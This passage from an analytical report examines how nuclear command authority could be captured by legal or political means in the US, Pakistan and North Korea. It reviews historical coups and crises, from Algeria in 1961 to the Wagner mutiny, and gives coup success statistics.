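The president would not need a majority for this. If every senator votes, 34 loyal ones are enough to prevent a conviction, sustain a veto and return the president to power after the vice-president and cabinet have invoked the 25th Amendment. These senators would only have to vote with their party's leader, as senators often do, even if they opposed a nuclear strike or did not know that the president was considering one.

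Majorities in both chambers could also end investigations, approve a loyal vice-president if the post became vacant, and choose a loyal speaker. A Senate majority could confirm the president's choices for secretary of defence, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and commander of Strategic Command. These confirmations are the closest Congress comes to affecting how a nuclear order would be carried out, since the officials would normally join the call on which the president discusses it.

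But even a fully captured Congress could not lawfully give a president a third elected term. That requires a constitutional amendment, which 38 of the 50 states must ratify. A president who wanted to keep control of the arsenal for longer would have to capture many state legislatures as well, or persuade the armed forces to ignore the constitution.

A group that did not hold the presidency would need far more from Congress. It could install its own Speaker of the House as president by removing both the president and the vice-president, but each removal would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

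### Appointing and dismissing officers

A president can also change who would receive a nuclear order. American law lets the president remove officers from their posts, though in peacetime it does not let the president expel them from the armed forces without a court-martial. Because three- and four-star ranks belong to particular posts, a general who loses such a post usually has to retire.

On 21 February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, less than halfway through a four-year term. The same evening Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the head of the navy and the deputy head of the air force, and announced that he was looking for new judge advocates general, the most senior lawyers in the army, navy and air force. In August Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two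 months earlier the agency had made a preliminary assessment that American strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump said they had obliterated it.

Hegseth argued that presidents are entitled to choose their own military advisers and that earlier presidents had dismissed generals too. He later told senior officers that it was nearly impossible to change a culture with the people who had helped create it. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks. In an official account, the Pentagon attributed Kruse's removal to a loss of confidence.

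Five former defence secretaries, including James Mattis, who had served under Trump, called the February dismissals reckless. In a letter to Congress, they wrote that the firings raised troubling questions about whether the administration wanted to politicise the military and remove legal limits on the president's power. They asked the Senate not to confirm any replacements until the administration had justified each dismissal. Seven weeks after Brown's removal, the Senate confirmed Dan Caine, a retired lieutenant general, as chairman by 60 votes to 25. Caine had not held any of the senior posts that the law normally requires, so Trump had to waive the requirement.

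Hegseth was right that a president may dismiss generals. Civilian control would mean little if officers could keep their posts against an elected president's wishes. The former secretaries were concerned about the reason for the dismissals and the effect on the officers who remained. The law can't easily separate dismissals for poor judgement from dismissals for excessive independence, because it lets a president replace a commander in the same way for either reason.

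The dismissals did not change the nuclear launch procedure, and none of the officers named here led Strategic Command. But Brown, as chairman, would have been on the call and was one of the few people who could question a president in person. The judge advocates general do not approve nuclear orders, but they lead the corps that supply many of the military's legal advisers, including those who review war plans. If these lawyers conclude that raising objections will end their careers, a president could face less resistance to an unusual order, which needs new planning and legal review. Replacing the lawyers would matter less for a standard option from the black book, which has already passed that review.

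There is no public evidence that anyone chose the new officers for their willingness to carry out an unlawful nuclear order. But a president who wanted such officers could use the same powers, and would need only a Senate majority to confirm the permanent replacements. Individual senators can delay confirmations. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for most of the year over the Pentagon's abortion policy. Other officers temporarily filled many of the vacant posts.

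### Pakistan's 27th Amendment

Pakistan's parliament took five days to change the constitutional rules for commanding the country's armed forces. The government presented the 27th Amendment in the Senate on Saturday, 8 November 2025. The Senate passed it on Monday and the National Assembly on Wednesday, each with the required two-thirds majority, according to Arab News' *Pakistan’s lower house passes 27th constitutional amendment*. The Assembly's version differed from the Senate's, so the Senate had to consider it again. Nukta, a Pakistani news site, reported that one Islamist party's lawmakers voted against the amendment, while members of former prime minister Imran Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, boycotted the proceedings and tore up copies of the bill. The president signed the amendment on 13 November.

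The final text, printed in The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), contains these changes to military command:

- The army chief also becomes chief of the defence forces, a new post.
- The post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, which coordinated the army, navy and air force, ends on 27 November 2025.
- The prime minister appoints the commander of the National Strategic Command on the army chief's recommendation. The commander must come from the army.
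- Field marshals and their naval and air force equivalents keep their rank and uniform for life. They have the same immunity as the president, and parliament can remove them only through the procedure for impeaching a president.

The amendment also created a new constitutional court and barred all courts from questioning a constitutional amendment "on any ground whatsoever". Asim Munir, the army chief, was the immediate beneficiary of the military changes. The government had promoted him to field marshal after Pakistan's conflict with India in May 2025.

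Officials presented the amendment as a technical update to modernise military command. Law minister Azam Nazeer Tarar said that Munir's title of field marshal is for life but his job as army chief has a five-year term, according to Dawn's *How does the 27th Constitutional Amendment Bill change the military leadership structure?* (2025). He added that parliament, not the prime minister, could revoke the title. Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, defended the reforms as a way to unify command and strengthen deterrence.

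Critics thought the amendment made military dominance permanent. *Pakistan dispatch* (2025), published by the legal news service JURIST, described it as placing the "supremacy of uniform over ballot" in the constitution. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) warned that Munir would have full command of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the nuclear stockpile. The Indian news site Firstpost reported that Dawn saw the amendment as moving control away from the National Command Authority, the committee that decides on nuclear use.

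Tarar's distinction is correct, since the amendment lets the government decide what a field marshal does after leaving command. However, the criticism about the nuclear forces concerns the powers of the army chief's job, so the distinction does not answer it. The amendment does not mention the Strategic Plans Division or give the army chief the right to order nuclear use, but it prevents a prime minister from choosing a nuclear commander whom the army chief has not recommended.

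Later laws strengthened the army chief's position. Under changes to the Army Act, the strategic commander serves for three years, and the prime minister can grant another three on the army chief's recommendation. Nobody can challenge these appointments in court, and the Army Act's usual rules on retirement and removal do not apply to the commander, as The Express Tribune reported.

On 20 August 2026 the cabinet approved two more bills, and both chambers passed them the same day. The government had added them to the National Assembly's agenda as supplementary business. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) reported that the opposition boycotted the vote and walked out. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) places all the armed forces under the army chief's operational command. It also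 lets him retire or discharge their personnel, apparently except officers whom the constitution requires others to appoint. The act overrides any conflicting law.

The other bill, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), changes the National Command Authority itself. It gives the army chief the role of the chairman, whose post was abolished, and makes the commander of the National Strategic Command a member. The government described these as follow-on changes to make the law match the constitution.

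The number of seats appears unchanged. Under the 2010 law, the prime minister and four ministers sat with the chairman and the heads of the army, navy and air force. The army chief now fills the chairman's seat, and the strategic commander has the army chief's old seat. Civilians therefore still seem to have a five-to-four majority, but the four officers now include both the army chief and a commander he recommended.

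If the committee decides by majority vote, a general who had the support of all four officers would need only one civilian vote to win. A group that captured the prime minister's office would have a harder time, because the army chief controls much of what happens after the vote. The amendment therefore transferred much of the practical ability to use nuclear weapons, but not the legal authority.

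Pakistan has transferred legal authority over its nuclear weapons before. An earlier ordinance made the president chairman of the National Command Authority and the prime minister vice-chairman, according to Dawn's *President to head Command Authority*. In 2009 President Asif Ali Zardari handed the chairmanship to the prime minister.

### North Korea's law and constitution

In North Korea the leader uses law mainly to announce and formalise powers he already has. A 2013 law gave the final decision on nuclear use to the supreme commander of the army. In September 2022 the Supreme People's Assembly, the country's parliament, adopted a nuclear law that transferred this decision to the president of state affairs. Kim Jong Un held both posts, so the decision stayed with him.

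The 2022 law also creates an organisation to help Kim make nuclear decisions, but does not give its members a veto. The South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu suggests in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network, that they might include senior party officials and military commanders.

The most unusual clause in North Korea's nuclear law covers an attack on the leadership. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport 2022) reports that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, the country is to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. Lee thought this pointed toward an automated system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which could send launch orders if the leadership was dead. Lee also thought that reading the clause as delegating authority to commanders went too far.

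North Korea's constitution, the text of which South Korea's government released in May 2026, makes delegation more plausible. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission (another translation of Kim's title) and allows him to delegate to the state nuclear command organisation the authority to use them. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats this as a new step toward decentralised command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it more likely that North Korea had such plans for years and has now made them public. The text permits delegation but does not require it, and nobody outside the country knows whether Kim has delegated any authority.

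The same constitution removes the assembly's power to recall Kim, though the assembly still elects the chairman every five years. Kim can now veto its laws, remove its members and, between sessions, dismiss its head, according to 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026). These changes probably make little difference to Kim, because each district has only one candidate and the assembly has never been able to oppose him. They matter more for a group that wanted to replace him, since it could no longer claim to have removed him lawfully through an assembly vote.

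The provisions on retaliation would also be a problem for such a group. They are meant to deter a foreign attack, and the published wording is unclear on whether officers should treat a domestic coup as an attack by "hostile forces". If Kim had delegated authority to the nuclear command organisation, killing or arresting him might leave its members with control of the weapons and no clear instructions on whom to obey.

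The parliaments of Pakistan and North Korea both approved the new rules. The rules faced real opposition in Pakistan, but the opponents had too few votes and only days to organise. A leader or army chief with enough support in the legislature can gain control over nuclear forces entirely by constitutional means.

### Whether constitutional government can control nuclear weapons

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that the problem goes deeper than any particular law. He compared nuclear policy to guardianship, Plato's idea that a small group with special knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl thought democracies had handed enormously important decisions to such a group without ever really choosing to. Citizens can take back a decision they have delegated, but he doubted that they could take back control they had never had.

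Dahl rejected the usual defence of guardianship, that nuclear strategy is too technical for ordinary citizens. He argued that the most important questions are moral ones, such as how many deaths a war aim can justify, and that knowing how missiles work does not make someone better at answering them. He suggested that randomly selected citizens could study such issues with expert help. This might improve policy made over months or years, including the options that planners prepare, but it could not help once a president was on the phone to the command centre.

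Elaine Scarry (2014), a literary scholar, argues more radically in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the US constitution because they bypass two kinds of consent. Congress is supposed to decide whether the country goes to war. The population is also supposed to have a say, because a conventional war needs many soldiers, who can refuse to fight. Nuclear weapons let a handful of people kill millions, so a leader no longer needs either kind of consent. Scarry concludes that the only solution is to eliminate nuclear weapons.

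Her legal argument is vulnerable. She bases the soldiers' role partly on the Second Amendment right to bear arms, which she reads as spreading military power across the population, but no court has applied that amendment to nuclear weapons. Congress has also paid for the arsenal since the 1940s, which a court might treat as a form of consent. But her point about numbers does not depend on the Second Amendment. To invade a country without Congress, a president would need tens of thousands of people to cooperate for weeks, while a nuclear strike would require a few dozen at most for a few minutes.

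In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney calls nuclear weapons inherently despotic because the decision to use them is very fast, belongs to one person, and affects people who cannot make their interests count at that moment. Unlike Scarry, he places much of the cause outside the constitution, since rival states that can destroy each other within half an hour each have a reason to concentrate authority. He therefore looks to arms control and mutual restraint between states to make constitutional government safer.

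Defenders of sole authority accept that it concentrates power but consider this necessary for deterrence. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that a single executive could act more decisively, secretly and quickly than a group. A president would have only a few minutes to respond to a Russian missile attack, which is too little time for Congress to meet. An enemy that expected the United States to still be debating its response when the missiles landed might be more tempted to attack.

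This is a strong argument for letting one person order retaliation during an attack, but it is much weaker when the president starts the process and has time to consult. In that case, supporters argue instead that the United States promises to defend its allies, by using nuclear weapons first if necessary, and that an enemy might doubt this promise if Congress had to approve. The strength of that argument depends on how much the threat of first use adds to deterrence, which is hard to measure.

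Two or three people, rather than one, could also make a fast decision, agreeing on a secure line within minutes if all of them could be reached. Requiring a second person's consent would offer little protection against capture if the president could appoint and dismiss that person. It would offer more if that person held office independently, as the speaker of the House does, because a group would then have to capture both offices before it could lawfully order a first strike.

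## Nuclear arsenals during past coups and political crises

Nobody is known to have stolen a nuclear weapon during a coup, a mutiny or the collapse of a government. But Soviet plotters held their president's nuclear briefcase for two days in 1991. In 1999, Pakistan's army overthrew the prime minister who had authority over the country's nuclear weapons, which the army already controlled.

*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of four countries where political turmoil affected nuclear control: France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. Sokolski and Tertrais count nine states that had built nuclear weapons, including South Africa but not Israel, so nearly half had been through such a crisis.

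### The generals' revolt in Algeria, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers while scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara. Algeria was still French territory, and about 480,000 French military personnel were there to suppress an independence movement. The generals wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle, who had begun to speak of a sovereign Algerian state.

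De Gaulle had authority over the test. General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test group, had the device and could postpone the explosion. But the base got its supplies from Algiers and answered to a regional command there for territorial defence, so both sides had some claim to command it.

Tertrais reconstructed the next three days from memoirs, interviews and information from the French Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had postponed the test until 1 May because the device needed more work. On 22 April, within hours of learning of the coup, de Gaulle decided to bring the test forward, and Paris soon ordered Thiry to detonate the device on or after the 24th. Challe telephoned Thiry and asked him not to. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe said, "keep it for us, it will always be useful", and Thiry gave a vague reply.

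Thiry seems to have hesitated for about a day. The general commanding French forces in the Sahara joined the revolt, and his headquarters told every unit in the region, including the test site, to obey Challe. Some armoured troops at Reggan sympathised with the rebels, so the base commander kept them in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. Civilian engineers urged Thiry to go ahead with the test because the heat was affecting their instruments and they feared the rebels would use the device to blackmail Paris. When it was time to move the device to the test tower, a heavily guarded convoy left empty, and an engineer drove the core there in a small Citroën.

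Thiry detonated the device just after six on the morning of 25 April, despite sandstorms that would normally have justified a delay. The scientists had expected a yield of 6 to 18 kilotons, but estimates of the actual yield range from 0.7 to 1.2. Nobody at Reggan knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier.

The device would not have given the rebels a usable weapon, because it depended on equipment in the test tower, but they might have used it to bargain with Paris or to show that they controlled the Sahara. Tertrais found no evidence that they had planned to seize it, and thinks it was never really at risk of capture. He thinks de Gaulle hurried the test mainly to show that he was still in charge, while Thiry also worried about the device's security.

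Much of this evidence comes from participants' recollections decades later, and some of their accounts conflict. Pierre Messmer, the defence minister at the time, said in 1992 that he knew of no rebel pressure to stop the test. Giles, a defence analyst who contributed to the same volume, points out that the device may not have been ready any sooner, in which case Thiry hardly delayed the test.

### China's nuclear sites in the Cultural Revolution

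China's leader, Mao Zedong, encouraged the disorder that threatened the country's nuclear sites. He launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 to purge his critics, and called on young radicals known as Red Guards to carry it out. He also had the final say over the nuclear programme. An organisation called 22 Base stored the warheads, and the Second Artillery, a new missile force, operated the missiles.

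In September 1966, engineers at the main weapons factory in Qinghai province split into rival factions, according to Stokes's chapter on China. A month later the Second Artillery fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas, and the warhead exploded in Xinjiang as planned. Some people thought the launch was unauthorised. Nie Rongzhen, who led the nuclear programme, later called it "a somewhat risky assignment", which suggests that senior leaders had approved it, perhaps under pressure from radicals.

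In January 1967 a radical group from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew, tried to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie had them intercepted. The following month Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the Lop Nur test base unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. In Qinghai, members of a faction at the weapons factory helped to occupy a newspaper office, and soldiers killed 169 civilians when they retook it. Premier Zhou Enlai then declared martial law in the province and put the factory under army control. By June the situation was calm enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb.

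Nobody is known to have refused a nuclear order during this period. Zhou and Nie kept control by sending in troops, which worked because the troops obeyed them. Wang is harder to classify because he threatened to seize a nuclear site to protect it from a movement that Mao, his own leader, had started. Mao could easily have seen that as rebellion.

The army's loyalty became less certain in October 1969, when Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, put the armed forces on higher alert, apparently without asking Mao. Stokes writes that Mao regarded this as close to a coup and may have feared that Lin would try to seize the nuclear weapons. Lin died in a plane crash two years later.

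By then officers had begun moving the main warhead store to tunnels in the Qinling mountains, in China's interior. When Stokes wrote, China still kept most of its warheads there, separately from the missiles and under the control of the party's Central Military Commission. He thinks the turmoil contributed to this arrangement, but fear of a Soviet attack may have contributed too. The evidence for the whole period is thin, and it doesn't show how close any faction came to obtaining a finished warhead.

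### The Soviet coup of August 1991

The men who tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, already held most of the important offices around him. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, defence minister Dmitri Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB security service. Gorbachev had authority over the nuclear arsenal. The rocket forces, air force, navy and army had the missiles and aircraft, while a directorate of the defence ministry kept the warheads.

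On 18 August, while Gorbachev was on holiday in Crimea, the plotters cut his communications, including those of the officers who carried his nuclear briefcase. The officers took orders only from the president, but his KGB guards decided who could reach him. Yazov ordered a colonel to bring the briefcase to Moscow, and it arrived the next evening. Gorbachev regained control about 73 hours after losing it.

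*Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), published in the Los Angeles Times the day after the coup collapsed, reported that the plotters were believed to have had all the launch codes. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, told the newspaper that the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, could launch strategic weapons by combining Gorbachev's codes with Yazov's. The article said that Moiseyev had supported the coup, but the next day the newspaper printed a correction saying that this had not been established. Gorbachev had just made Moiseyev defence minister and said that Moiseyev had not supported the coup.

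David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, found that the heads of the rocket forces, air force and navy did not support the coup. The air force commander, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, openly refused the plotters' orders. Mikhail Tsypkin, a specialist on the Russian military, wrote that the three commanders decided to cut the plotters off from the nuclear command network. Yuri Maksimov, who led the rocket forces, also visibly lowered the alert level of mobile missiles, reportedly to reassure the US government. Another author, Peter Pry, thought he did this to supervise the missile crews more closely.

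If these accounts are right, the plotters had the briefcases but not the cooperation they needed to use them. But Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, argues that the plotters bypassed the commanders on the morning of 19 August and raised the alert level of the whole nuclear force for several hours. A submarine captain recalled that all the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk told Sokov that personnel had loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft and given the crews envelopes with codes and targets. The crews had to be ready to take off within an hour of an order. Shaposhnikov commanded the air force but could not prevent this.

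Both accounts might be true if the commanders acted after the alert began, but the published evidence does not establish the timing. Sokov thinks that, with Gorbachev out of contact, the plotters could have ordered retaliation if the early warning system had registered an attack, but he does not know whether they could have launched without such a warning. Pauly and Sagan, political scientists who assessed his chapter, consider it plausible that they could. There is no sign that the plotters tried.

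The record is detailed but contradictory. Technical information about the briefcases remains secret, and the Khabarovsk story comes from one person. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* contains conflicting accounts of Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the army's ground forces. Sokov names him as a leader of the coup, while Pauly and Sagan say he opposed it.

According to Sokov, three people could take nuclear control away from the president: the KGB chairman, who could isolate him, and the defence minister and chief of the General Staff, who ran the command system. The crews near Khabarovsk were not part of the plot, but they followed what looked like a valid alert order, as their training required. Nobody gave a launch order, which would have been a much harder test of their obedience.

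The government soon took the leader's bodyguards and communications away from the KGB and put them under separate agencies, so that no single official could isolate a president again. As far as Sokov knows, it did not change the nuclear command system. Even so, in 1995 the presidential chief of security, Alexander Korzhakov, reportedly said "Whoever has the button has the power" when he took President Boris Yeltsin's briefcase while Yeltsin was having a heart attack.

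### Divided loyalties after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, officers in charge of nuclear weapons had to decide which state to serve. Sokov describes how Ukraine persuaded many of them to change sides. A general commanding heavy bombers at Uzin refused an order to move them to Russia, and about half of his division's officers swore allegiance to Ukraine. By the end of April 1992, officers in all the strategic missile and bomber units in Ukraine had also sworn allegiance. Personnel at two weapons storage sites began to do so in May, which gave Ukraine physical control of some warheads.

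Ukraine still lacked the codes to arm the weapons. Its experts advised against trying to become a nuclear power, mainly because maintaining the weapons would have required an expensive new industry, and the United States pressed it to give them up. Russia eventually received all the weapons. But for months, a few units could move part of an arsenal from one government to another, without fighting, by changing their allegiance.

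### Pakistan, 1999

When Pakistan's army seized power in October 1999, it had already been looking after the nuclear programme for six years. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani officer who worked in the organisation that managed the programme, says the army took over this role in July 1993. The army chief had forced the president and the prime minister to resign after a long feud. The departing president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, did not trust the interim government, so he gave the programme's secret documents to the army.

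Before that, elected prime ministers often had little control. Benazir Bhutto, who took office in 1988, said information about the programme was kept from her, although the army chief of the time denied it. In 1989 she accepted a briefing on Pakistan's nuclear progress from the CIA director, after which the president and the army chief no longer trusted her.

In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, nominally had final authority to launch nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999) called this authority "merely symbolic" because the weapons lacked coded locks. When Sharif tried to replace the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, the army removed Sharif from office. The armed forces uniformly supported the coup, and there is no report of anyone in the nuclear forces refusing to accept it.

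Feroz Khan concludes that Pakistan was never in serious danger of losing control of its arsenal. He helped to run the system, so he knows it well but may not be impartial. Giles and other contributors to the volume doubt that control was so firm, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad for years. Those sales are evidence of poor control over designs and equipment, but they do not show that anyone outside the army could have used a weapon.

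Pakistan's coup did not endanger custody of its nuclear weapons, because the army that took power already had practical control of them. The coup gave the army the formal authority that it had lacked. Of all these episodes, this one comes closest to the kind of capture that this report examines. However, a political group without that control would have to take office first and hope that the army followed.

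### Incirlik, 2016

Turkey's coup attempt of July 2016 involved Incirlik, an air base where several dozen American nuclear bombs were stored. The Turkish air force runs the base and shares it with American units. The US president had authority over the bombs, and American personnel had custody of them. The Jordan Times' *Nuclear weapons in civil war zones* noted that rebel aircraft flew from the base. The base's electricity was cut off, and the government later arrested its Turkish commander for his alleged part in the coup.

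Rofer (2016), who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory for 35 years, wrote in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?* that the danger to the bombs at Incirlik was "not much". Turkish troops probably guarded the outer fence, but the bombs were in underground vaults inside a separate area with two more fences and sensors. Intruders would have had to fight American guards and then get past the weapons' locks. Rofer had no special knowledge of Incirlik and assumed that its security resembled that of other American sites.

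Robert Peurifoy, an engineer who had helped design early versions of the locks, trusted them less and warned, "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud."

There is no public evidence that the plotters wanted the bombs, so the guards' defences were never tested. Rofer chose to deal mainly with thieves and rebels. A Turkish government that decided to take the bombs would have had far more troops and time than either. It would still have lacked the codes and any legal claim to use the bombs, which is an advantage of dividing authority and custody between two countries.

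### The Wagner mutiny, 2023

On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Russian mercenary company Wagner, began a mutiny against the country's military leaders. His fighters took over an army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance and drove toward Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. Prigozhin called off the advance the next day after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal, and he died in a plane crash two months later.

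President Vladimir Putin kept his authority over the arsenal throughout Wagner's mutiny, and the defence ministry kept custody of the warheads. Whether Wagner sought nuclear weapons is disputed. Reuters traced one of its convoys to within about 100 kilometres of Voronezh-45, a nuclear storage base, but could not trace it further. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said that fighters had reached the base and intended to take small Soviet-era nuclear devices. The White House said it could not corroborate this and had seen no sign that nuclear weapons were at risk. Budanov had an interest in making Russia look unstable, and nobody has published evidence that the fighters got inside.

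Prigozhin's political demands may have mattered more. He wanted Putin to dismiss the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, whose offices come with Russia's other two nuclear briefcases. If Prigozhin had also been able to choose their successors, he could have gained influence over the top of the command system without physical access to a warhead. Much of the army neither joined him nor tried to stop him, which helped him get as far as he did but gave him no control over the forces that carry out nuclear orders.

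### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Two American officials, under different presidents, reportedly tried to make sure that the president could not order a nuclear strike without their knowledge. The officials were not plotting to take power, and neither president gave such an order.

In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, in August 1974, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger worried about the president's state of mind. Newspapers reported within weeks of Nixon's resignation that Schlesinger had watched for orders that bypassed the normal chain of command. According to later accounts, including Schlesinger's own recollections, he also told commanders to check any nuclear order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. No written instruction has been published, so it is uncertain exactly what he said and which officers would have acted on it.

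The evidence about General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is better. On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd of President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, phoned Milley to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that Milley then called in senior officers from the Pentagon's command centre. He told them to follow the launch procedure whatever anyone said, reminded them that he was part of it, and had each of them confirm that they understood.

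That September, Milley told senators that he had only reviewed the existing process with his staff and had not tried to change it. The chairman normally joins the call about a nuclear order, so asking officers to include him could have meant only asking them to follow normal procedure. Schlesinger had a stronger legal position because he was a civilian within the chain of command.

Critics said neither man had the right to put conditions on an elected president's orders. Alexander Vindman, a retired army officer who had testified against Trump in his first impeachment, said that if the report was true, Milley had violated civilian control and should resign. Congress and the cabinet, unlike an unelected general, have lawful ways to remove a president they consider unfit. A less scrupulous general could use the same fears to gain a personal veto over the president's orders.

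The charge against Milley depends on details that the public record doesn't settle. A reminder to consult him if there was time would have fitted the procedure, but a promise never to act without him would not have. Either way, Milley could at most have delayed a strike. He gained no power to order one, which makes these cases very different from a coup. But both cases show that a senior official who speaks to a few officers can alter how a nuclear order might be handled, without changing any law or telling the president.

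### Have arsenals really stayed secure?

Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department analyst writing in The Jordan Times, lists France, China and the Soviet Union as countries whose arsenals stayed safe through serious unrest. But he calls it a leap to assume that weapons in Pakistan or North Korea would be safe in future. The table compares the six cases in which people challenged a government.

| Case | Did the challengers gain nuclear authority? | Did they gain weapons? | Public record |
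|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1961 | No | No, though they asked for the test device | Good on events, weaker on motives |
| China, 1966–69 | No | None known | Thin |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | They held the president's briefcase but had no lawful authority | Some units apparently followed their alert order | Detailed but contradictory |
| Pakistan, 1999 | Yes, by taking over the government | The army already had them | Fairly good, mostly from insiders |
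| Incirlik, 2016 | No | No known attempt | Thin on the bombs |
| Wagner, 2023 | No | Disputed claim of an attempt | Thin and partisan |

Six cases are too few to show that the risk is low. If each crisis had a one-in-four chance of ending with a weapon in unauthorised hands, there would still be about an 18% chance that none of the six would end that way. Governments may also have kept other incidents secret.

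The usual conclusion also considers only theft. If capturing the office that controls the weapons also counts, Pakistan's army succeeded completely and the Soviet plotters partly succeeded for about two days. Pakistan's weapons stayed safe from theft because their guards obeyed the new rulers, which is what anyone seizing a government would want.

Pauly and Sagan judge a near miss by how close disaster came, whether planned safeguards or luck prevented it, and whether the state learned from the episode. Luck seems to have played a large part in the French and Soviet cases. France had no known plan for a revolt around a test site, and Thiry had to decide what to do. In Azerbaijan in January 1990, according to Sokov, a bomber crew had to scare a crowd off a runway with cannon fire before they could fly nuclear weapons out. In Moscow the following year, much may have depended on the commanders'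 refusal, which no procedure required.

Military unity helped too. Pakistan's officers acted together, and French soldiers were very reluctant to fight one another. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a nuclear force split into armed factions that each claimed to be the lawful command.

Tertrais and Brian Jenkins, an American terrorism researcher, drew different lessons from the French case. In a 2008 book, Jenkins wrote that he had once repeated the story of the hurried test, but that French officials had convinced him it belonged in the category of "never happened". On that view, experts should stop using it as a warning about nuclear terrorism. Tertrais replies that the test was hurried and that Challe tried to stop it, though the rebels were never close to having a bomb. He thinks the episode shows that an unauthorised group could realistically capture a device,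 especially in a new nuclear state with a confused chain of command.

Tertrais has better evidence because he used documents and named witnesses who were at Reggan, while Jenkins relied on intelligence officials who may not have known what happened there. But the evidence supports his point about divided command more strongly than his warning about capture. Jenkins later wrote a short book about the revolt, *When Armies Divide*. According to Devost's review, it examines whether the generals or the Algerians wanted the device, whether France hurried the test to keep it from them, and what each possibility would mean for weak nuclear states.

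Feaver noticed that control of the weapons became a symbol of power in all four of the volume's cases. He tentatively suggests that other countries could encourage safe custody by making it a condition for recognising any new government. He acknowledges that this policy would have required the United States to recognise the plotters in August 1991. A group that took over an arsenal's command system might gain foreign acceptance simply because other governments feared what would happen if it lost control.

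Governments have often responded to these crises by concentrating control further. In 1962 de Gaulle proposed that voters elect the president directly, partly because he thought a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons needed the legitimacy of a popular vote. China gathered its warheads into one central store, and Musharraf put Pakistan's nuclear organisations under a single command. These changes made it harder for a rebellious general or a mob to get hold of a weapon, but they also made the top offices more worth capturing.

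## How many people past coups needed

Nuclear-armed states have had too few crises to show how many people a takeover needs, but other countries have had hundreds of coups. In many of them, a few hundred soldiers or fewer took over the government while the rest of the army did nothing. A similar takeover might be enough to gain control of an arsenal, but a launch also requires particular people to act.

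### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive. This excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions. The definition does not require any deaths, and most attempts are bloodless. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

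Powell and Thyne combined 14 earlier lists of coups and checked the doubtful cases against newspapers and other records. They found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Coups have become less common since the mid-1960s, but not less successful. Of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010, 12 succeeded.

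These odds apply only to groups that openly tried to take power. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression, so a plot that the police broke up or its members abandoned does not count as a failure. Any given group of plotters presumably has a much lower than one in two chance of ending up in power.

They also left out 52 executive coups, so the success rate covers only attempts to remove a leader.

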